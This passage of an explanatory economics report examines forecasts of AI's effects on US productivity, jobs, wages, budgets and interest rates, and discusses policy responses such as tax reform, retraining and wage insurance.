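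The MIT Stone Center averages these gains over the six years from 2024 and gets 0.12 percentage points (pp) a year in the modest scenario, 0.51 pp in the substantial one and 2.10 pp in the extreme one. The modest scenario reaches about the same total as Acemoglu's forecast in six years instead of ten, and the substantial scenario's yearly gain is slightly below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 pp. The gains come late in the period, so AI adds more than these averages to TFP growth in the last year before 2030: 0.2 pp in the modest scenario, 1.3 pp in the substantial one and 6.3 pp in the extreme one.

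Korinek and colleagues say the substantial scenario is comparable to several earlier forecasts, including the Penn Wharton Budget Model's. But the Penn Wharton group expects a GDP gain of only 1.5 percent by 2035, which is closer to the modest scenario.

### Output, jobs and wages in 2030

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
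| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Wages outside cognitive work rise because that work complements cognitive work. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, uses construction as an example. If AI speeds up designs and permits, firms start more building projects and compete for the same builders.

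In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, since 45 percent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 percent of the economy without AI. Owners of capital receive the entire gain in output, which raises their income by 81 percent.

These results depend heavily on how fast firms can add capital. The extreme scenario needs a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues admit they assume that capital responds more strongly than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They justify this by noting that investors worldwide finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build. If capital responded a third as strongly, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent higher, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher.

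How quickly wages adjust mostly determines whether cognitive workers as a group take lower pay or some of them lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, their pay falls 42 percent below what it would have been without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay ends up 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but unemployment among them reaches 24 percent.

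### Why faster research adds so little

Better ideas also raise productivity in this model, but they add well under 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. One reason is that the research budget at any given date is the same share of GDP with or without AI. AI therefore increases research effort only as much as it increases GDP, and most of that increase comes shortly before 2030.

The short horizon matters even more. If AI had directly raised research effort by 10 percent in mid-2026 and firms could use every new idea immediately, the paper's equation for ideas would give a TFP gain of only about 0.3 percent by 2030. Doubling research effort would give about 3 percent, as much as everything else in the substantial scenario combined.

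The model also doesn't let research improve AI itself. If AI helps build better AI, the user has to enter the result by hand, as a larger cost saving or a wider range of tasks. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth of some research models, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. More than one economist who read a draft thought it underestimated how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

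### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's other omissions also make its projected gains too small. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so AI never does an electrician's work. It also leaves out spending on data centre construction, which is already raising GDP.

Other simplifications make the gains too large or the losses too small. The model leaves out financial crises, as well as recessions in which people who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more job losses. It also assumes that a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* notes that the scenarios exclude political resistance, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. They also exclude catastrophic risks from AI.

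Some economists who commented on the draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

### When could we tell the scenarios apart?

Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The paper's growth curves suggest that data on use will be the most helpful of the three. In mid-2026, AI did about 1.4 percent of all work tasks (10 percent of 14 percent). By the start of 2028, that share would reach 2.2 percent in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 7.4 percent in the extreme one.

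The TFP gains at that point would be about 0.4, 0.9 and 2.7 percent. TFP statistics are too erratic to show the half-point difference between the first two. A good survey of how much work people do with AI could detect a near-doubling much sooner.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, and the final sample has 69 economists, so they may not represent the profession well.

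Participants first estimated how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

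Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. AI agents already finish many day-long programming tasks, so AI has roughly reached the level the slow scenario describes for software, four years early. Robots have not made comparable progress.

The median economist expected much better AI but forecast GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year for 2025 to 2029, and the other groups gave almost the same figure. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were lower, at between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The next table shows the median forecasts if AI progress is rapid, for which Karger and colleagues combined the two groups of AI experts.

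| Group | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | GDP growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists also expected unemployment of 6 percent in 2030 if progress is rapid, compared with 5 percent otherwise, and a labour share of 52 percent instead of 54. They said they were cautious mainly because firms had taken a long time to benefit from electricity and computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that they also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Participants with the highest growth forecasts more often expected scientific breakthroughs.

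The forecasts in the first column are less cautious than they look because they are averages over five years, and AI would reach the rapid scenario only near the end of that period. If growth stayed at 2.4 percent through 2027, it would have to exceed 4.5 percent in each of the last two years to average 3.3 percent. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by a similar average of about 3.4 percent a year from 2024 to the start of 2030, but AI does only 12 percent of all tasks. Economists therefore expect about the same growth from AI that surpasses people at most tasks as the model predicts from far more limited AI.

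Their forecasts for labour productivity do not quite match each other, either. For 2030, the median economist expects growth of 2.0 percent a year if AI progress is slow, 2.5 percent if it is moderate and 3.2 percent if it is rapid. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities for each scenario gives 2.4 percent, but their median overall forecast is 2.0 percent. Medians do not have to average out exactly, but some economists may have based their overall forecast on past trends and considered better AI only when asked about it.

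### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, but Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts comes from differences between scenarios, which reflect disagreement about AI's capabilities.

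A rough calculation with the economists' GDP forecasts for 2025 to 2029 shows how the share can be so small. If one scenario has probability p, then

variance between scenarios = p × (1 − p) × (difference in growth)²

The rapid-progress scenario has a 14 percent probability and a growth forecast of 3.3 percent. Growth in the other two scenarios must then average about 2.4 percent for the overall forecast to be 2.5 percent. That is a difference of 0.9 points, which makes the variance between scenarios about 0.1. The middle 80 percent of the economists' combined forecasts runs from 0.7 to 4.6 percent, which implies a total variance of about 2.2. Differences between scenarios therefore account for roughly 5 percent of the total variance.

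But the other 95 percent includes both disagreement about the economics of AI and uncertainty about events that could change growth even if AI did not exist, such as a recession, a war or a change in immigration. Karger and colleagues also combine the slow and moderate scenarios in this analysis, so it leaves out disagreement about which of the two is more likely.

The forecasts for rapid AI progress are better evidence for their conclusion. The median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent by 2050 if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work. Models in which AI can replace workers throughout the economy give growth of 30 percent or more. The AI imagined is similar in both cases, so the disagreement is about what it would do to the economy. Individual economists are also unsure, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent.

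Cunningham compared published forecasts, which assume very different kinds of AI. Acemoglu's assumes AI will affect less than 5 percent of the economy, while the models with the fastest growth assume it will do nearly everything. Different views about AI could explain much of the gap between the forecasts, even if economists who imagine the same AI also disagree.

### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long someone who lost a job to it would need to find a new one. The researchers then put each person's answers into the model, rather than asking people about GDP.

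The typical respondent expects that by 2030 AI will manage six of the eight tasks, people will use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and suitable tasks will take about a third less time. The researchers could run 3,259 people's answers through the model, and the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent, and Anthropic puts about a tenth of respondents near the extreme scenario.

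These answers imply average growth of about 3.4 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median was 2.4 percent. The two surveys had different participants and took place months apart, but most people probably do not connect AI's abilities with economic growth as the model does.

The choice of tasks may also have pushed the result up. The researchers converted cognitive workers' median answer into an estimate that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. Yet when asked how much of their own working time goes to tasks AI will be able to do by then, these workers gave a median answer of 27 percent. Using that figure instead would cut the estimated TFP gain by about 60 percent. People know their own jobs better than a list of other people's tasks, but they may underestimate how replaceable they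 are.

### Does the record of AI forecasts help?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

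Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the actual score was 40.7 percent. On a cybersecurity test, however, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

This record is a reason to distrust the probabilities in Karger and colleagues' survey, especially since superforecasters thought rapid progress even less likely than economists did. But if rapid progress had a probability of 50 percent instead of 14, and slow progress only 10 percent, the economists' weighted forecast for labour productivity growth would rise only from 2.4 to 2.8 percent a year.

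Errors about revenue are more relevant to productivity, because companies keep paying for AI only if they find it useful. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. People who underestimated AI's capabilities also underestimated demand for it. But $100 billion is about a third of a percent of US GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. And the productivity gain depends on how much customers save beyond what they pay for AI, which revenue doesn't measure.

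We cannot yet infer much about the company leaders' economic forecasts from their record on capabilities. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. Unemployment reaches that range only in the extreme scenario, and nobody can check the prediction until 2030.

Even if forecasters predict AI's capabilities correctly, they could also misjudge how quickly firms will use it. If AI reaches the extreme scenario's capabilities and cost savings but firms use it at the modest scenario's rate, TFP rises 4.8 percent by 2030 (0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.60), a third of the extreme scenario's 14.4 percent.

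## What follows for budgets, interest rates, competition and workers?

Governments cannot wait until 2030 to learn which forecast is right, because budgets and interest rates already depend on one.

### Counting on AI in the budget

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included a productivity gain from AI in its ten-year projections for the first time. The CBO assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points (pp) a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in businesses outside farming, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026).

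The effect on the deficit builds slowly. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel 2026) projects that federal revenue will rise from $5.9 trillion in 2027 to $8.3 trillion in 2036. If output is 0.1 percent higher in the first year and 1 percent higher in the tenth, and revenue rises in proportion, the government collects about $400 billion more over the decade. Higher interest payments and some extra spending offset part of that. CBO's own rule of thumb, cited in Philip Luck's essay for CSIS, is that 0.1 pp of productivity growth changes ten-year deficits by roughly $300 billion. That is little more than 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion CBO expects the government to borrow from 2027 to 2036. By the same rule, Acemoglu's forecast would reduce borrowing by about $200 billion and Aghion and Bunel's by about $2 trillion.

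Luck warns against spending these gains before they arrive. He thinks much of the recent pickup in productivity came from firms shedding surplus workers, and calculates that the government will have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than expected if all of that part fades, or $1.1 trillion more if half of it does. But CBO's forecast depends less on the pickup than these figures imply. CBO expects potential output per member of the labour force to grow by 1.6 percent a year until 2030 and 1.4 percent after that, compared with 1.3 percent since 2008. If AI added nothing, that alone would make CBO's borrowing forecast about $300 billion too low. Luck's warning applies more strongly to the US administration, which expects GDP to grow by 3.0 percent a year.

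Even a very large gain would probably not balance the budget. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings Institution paper, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. They then list five things that could cancel more than half of the improvement:

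- people live longer and draw more in pensions and health care
- workers who lose their jobs need income support
- income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less
- interest rates rise
- an AI arms race raises defence spending.

The last is the most speculative, but the second and third follow directly from automation. The Budget Lab at Yale reached a similar result using forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) reports that the lab found AI could reduce the deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP, but by only 0.8 percent after accounting for people who stop working and for spending on those who lose their jobs.

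Over thirty years, the distribution of the gains matters as much as their size. Without any further boost from AI, CBO expects federal debt to reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate how far faster growth would lower that figure if tax and spending laws stayed the same:

| Extra TFP growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
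| 0.5 pp | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP |
| 0.5 pp | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49% of GDP |
| 1 pp | The richest fifth, from capital only | 49% of GDP |
| 1 pp | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 94% of GDP |

Growth increases twice as much in the third row as in the second, but debt falls no further. This is because Dynan and colleagues put the average tax rate on the extra capital income at 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent on the richest households' income as a whole.

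Most of the saving in the first row also depends on political restraint. Of the 39 points, 30 come from government spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Only 2 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Congress has usually let spending outside the big pension and health programmes grow about as fast as the economy. If it does so again, much of the saving will disappear.

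### Does AI allow lower interest rates?

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without more inflation, which would allow the Fed to lower interest rates. If wages rise by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.5 percent, the labour cost of each unit of output rises by about 2.5 percent. If productivity growth increases to 2.5 percent, that cost rises by only about 1.5 percent, and firms have less reason to raise prices.

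If the Fed missed such a change, it would keep interest rates too high. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth* adds that this would discourage the investment that is expanding the economy's capacity.

The main objection is that AI at first adds more to demand than to supply. A company building a data centre needs electricians, chips and power now, but the building produces nothing until it opens, and its customers may take years to become more productive. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) calls lower inflation from AI a long-run bet, at a time when AI is adding to inflation. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises. After inflation accelerated in October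 2026, many of them signalled support for raising rates further.

Expected income has a similar effect. People who think they will be richer in ten years want to spend some of the money today, and shareholders whose AI stocks have gone up can already do so. The economy cannot produce the future output early, so something has to persuade people to wait. That is the job of the neutral rate, the interest rate (after inflation) at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down. In the standard model of saving,

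neutral rate = people's impatience + growth in consumption per person ÷ willingness to postpone spending

Under the common assumption that the willingness to postpone is 1, an extra 0.5 percentage points of growth raises the neutral rate by the same amount. CBO similarly expects interest rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. Money from abroad could limit the increase.

Warsh could therefore be right about inflation and still wrong about the eventual level of interest rates. Faster productivity growth lowers inflation only until wages catch up with it. After that, the Fed's rate has to equal its 2 percent inflation target plus a higher neutral rate. During the productivity boom of the late 1990s, inflation stayed moderate, but the Fed never cut its main rate below 4.75 percent.

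AI could justify lower interest rates if it weakened demand, which might happen in two ways. If most of the gains went to rich owners of capital, who save much of their income, total spending might fall short of what the economy could produce. And if returns on AI investment disappointed investors, share prices could fall and weaken the economy. Warsh described that second risk in November, when he said that equity valuations could fall, "leading to an economic slowdown".

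If the productivity gains are as small as CBO assumes, they would lower inflation by about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to justify any change in interest rates. If they are large, the Fed would still do better to wait until growth in unit labour costs slows than to cut rates in advance, since demand is likely to rise first.

### Competition

Aghion and Bunel think market power could stifle the gains from AI, as it may have stifled those from the internet, because a few companies control much of the data and computing power that new competitors need.

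A high price moves money from customers to the seller, and it also stops some customers from buying. Suppose software that reviews leases costs $6 an hour to run and the seller charges $36. A law firm that pays a paralegal $40 an hour buys it. A firm in a cheaper town that pays $30 does not, although switching would save the economy $24 an hour. Market power therefore lowers the share of tasks in which AI is profitable to use, and a low value for that share is the main reason Acemoglu's estimate is low. Market power also weakens the incentive to invent, because a start-up that has to buy computing power from its largest rival may not expect to keep much of what it earns.

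So far, the market for AI models does not look like a monopoly. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI all entered after OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published models that anyone can download and run. Prices have also fallen more than they usually would under a monopoly. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $30 to process a million tokens (word fragments) of input. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents, one two-hundredth as much, for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with comparable results on many tests.

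This evidence is weaker further up the supply chain. Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out much of the world's computing power, have also invested in leading AI developers. Model prices could rise again if investors stop covering developers' losses and the weaker developers close. For now, there is a good case for inexpensive rules that would be worth having whether AI's gains are small or large, such as letting customers move their data between providers and examining exclusive deals between cloud companies and developers. Breaking up the largest companies would be riskier, because they also fund most of the investment.

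### Why automation can lower wages

Warsh told Congress that AI would bring more work and higher pay if it followed earlier trends, as FedScoop reports. In the task model, this depends on which of two effects is stronger. By definition,

average wage = labour share × output ÷ hours worked

Automation raises output per hour (the productivity effect). It also moves tasks from labour to capital, which lowers labour's share of income (the displacement effect).

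Suppose workers receive 60 percent of GDP, and AI takes over tasks for which they earned 1 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, each task's share of spending stays constant, so the labour share falls from 60 to 59 percent. That alone lowers the average wage by 1.7 percent, regardless of how much firms save. The productivity effect is 1 percent multiplied by the logarithmic cost saving.

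| Saving on the automated tasks | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Wages at first | Wages once capital has adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | +0.03% | −1.7% | −1.7% | +0.04% |
| 15% | +0.16% | −1.7% | −1.5% | +0.3% |
| 90% | +2.3% | −1.7% | +0.6% | +3.8% |

As long as the capital stock is fixed, the average wage rises only if AI saves more than about 80 percent of a task's cost. Automation that barely cuts costs, such as $39 software that replaces a $40 paralegal, is the worst kind for workers because the saving adds almost nothing to demand for other people's work. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this so-so automation.

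The last column is more encouraging. Automation at first makes capital scarce and raises its return, which leads firms to invest more. If they build enough to bring the rental price of capital back to its old level, the whole cost saving goes to wages, and the average wage rises even when the saving is small. How fast this happens depends on how easily investors can supply new capital, an assumption the 2030 scenarios also depend on heavily. The average also includes people who never lost a job, so it can rise even if displaced workers earn less. Dynan and colleagues cite Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), who found that ten years after mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

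Augmentation has no displacement effect on the average wage when σ is 1, but it can still hurt the people whose work it speeds up. One group of customer service staff, for example, became 14 percent more productive with AI. If σ is 0.5 and none of them can change occupation, the price of their work falls by more than their output rises, and their pay falls by 12 percent relative to everyone else's (1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88). This is why Acemoglu warns that AI could widen inequality even if, within a job, it helps the least skilled workers most.

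He finds that AI is unlikely to increase inequality as much as earlier automation did, because the exposed tasks are spread more evenly across social groups. But he finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality between workers, and he expects the gap between income from capital and income from work to widen. Wages in the tasks he expects AI to affect are only 2.46 percent of GDP, so even if AI automated all that work and created no new work, the labour share would fall by about 2.5 percentage points at σ = 1. A much larger fall would require AI to affect far more tasks than he expects.

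### Steering AI towards new tasks

New tasks for people reverse the displacement effect. In the example above, new work worth 1 percent of GDP would return the labour share to 60 percent. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore want governments to encourage AI that gives workers more expertise, such as a tool that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

Sensible, well-meaning companies can still automate work in ways that leave the economy worse off, partly because the US tax system favours machines. Dynan and colleagues put payroll taxes, which fund pensions and health care for older people, at roughly 15 percent of the cost of employing someone, before income tax. CBO estimates the tax on the return from new equipment at around 6 percent. Suppose payroll tax raises the cost of employing a worker from $35 to about $40. Replacing the worker with $38 software saves the firm $2, but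 if the worker's time is worth $35 elsewhere, the economy spends $3 more than before on the same work. Firms also have no reason to count what workers lose when they move to a worse job, or what society gains when a tool makes a whole occupation more skilled.

The usual objection is that governments cannot pick pro-worker technologies. A technology's effect often depends on the firm using it. The same language model can replace paralegals in one firm and make them faster in another, so an official deciding in advance which it would do could easily be wrong. Established firms and professions would also lobby for subsidies, or for protection from useful automation, by claiming that these measures help workers.

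This objection applies much more strongly to subsidies for particular products than to correcting the tax system, which only requires the government to stop favouring one side. Public research funding is in between. Governments already choose what to fund, and they buy a large share of health care and education, so they could pay for trials that test whether a tool helps nurses or teachers do more. The case for steering is also strongest if the gains from automation are small. Society would lose almost nothing by preventing automation that saves 2.5 percent, but it would give up most of AI's potential benefits if the saving were 90 percent.

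### Moving taxes away from work

Payroll taxes bring in $1.8 trillion a year, about a third of federal revenue. Replacing them with a consumption tax would require a rate of between 8 and 9 percent on all household spending, and more if food or rent were exempt. Workers would pay part of the new tax, but so would people who live off wealth. It would not favour machines over people, since it applies to whatever either of them produces. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), whom Dynan and colleagues cite, expect governments to rely increasingly on consumption taxes as capital's share of income rises.

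A partial shift from payroll taxes to general revenue, perhaps limited to low wages, is worth making whether AI's productivity gains are small or large, because it corrects an existing distortion. Replacing payroll taxes entirely makes sense only if labour's share of income falls a long way. Dynan and colleagues warn that funding pensions from general revenue would undermine Americans' view that they have earned their pensions through payroll taxes.

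Higher taxes on capital matter mainly if the gains from AI are large and go to owners of capital, as the table on federal debt shows. If the gains are small, there will be little extra capital income to tax. But these taxes discourage investment, and wages recover from automation only when firms invest more. Capital can also move abroad. A government would therefore do better to start by taxing unusually high profits and large inheritances, on which past capital gains often escape tax, rather than the return on new equipment.

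A tax on AI use is harder to defend. It would stop some so-so automation, since a 15 percent tax raises the price of $39 software to about $45, more than the paralegal costs. But it would also apply to tools that help her and to AI used in science. It would raise little money. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of about $100 billion in mid-2026, so a 10 percent tax would bring in at most $10 billion, or 0.2 percent of federal revenue. Officials would also have to decide which software counts as AI. The tax isn't worth having if productivity gains are small. Larger gains would increase its revenue, but taxes on consumption and profits could raise the same money with less harm. The remaining argument for it is that society might want to slow AI down to gain time to adjust, but that would mean accepting lower productivity growth rather than sharing the gains.

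### Retraining and insurance

Retraining has a mixed record in the United States, which spends less than a fifth as much of its GDP on training and employment services as the average rich country. Programmes do better when they select applicants and prepare them for specific occupations in which local employers are hiring. A review by Katz and colleagues (2022), cited by Dynan and colleagues, found that such programmes produce substantial and lasting increases in earnings. They are worth expanding whether the productivity gains from AI are small or large, as long as there are jobs to train for. If AI took over most tasks, new skills could be out of date before workers had finished learning them.

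Unemployment insurance already covers people who lose their jobs to AI, without requiring proof of the cause. It usually replaces about half the old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That is often too short for someone whose occupation is shrinking, but longer benefits make people search less urgently. Wage insurance avoids this problem because it pays only after someone finds new work. A programme that has since lapsed offered workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Under the same formula, a paralegal whose pay fell from $40 an hour to $30 would get $5 an hour. In one study that Dynan and colleagues cite, eligible workers found jobs more often than similar workers who were not eligible, and the two groups' long-run earnings were about the same.

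This kind of insurance is worth having whether the productivity gains are small or large, because it costs little if few people lose their jobs and grows automatically if many do. It should cover all laid-off workers, or at least everyone in a shrinking occupation, since it would be very hard to show that AI caused a particular dismissal.

A universal basic income would be expensive from the first day. Paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest. Funding it would require very large productivity gains, and it would be clearly better than insurance only if mass unemployment were permanent.

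Waiting for certainty can also do harm. Much of the policy debate about American jobs lost to Chinese imports in the 2000s took place only after the damage had become entrenched. Dynan and colleagues suggest passing some laws now that would take effect automatically, such as extra help for workers if unemployment stays above a set level, or government purchases of company stock if capital's share of national income passes a threshold. The thresholds would have to use figures that statisticians rarely revise by much, which rules out quarterly productivity growth.
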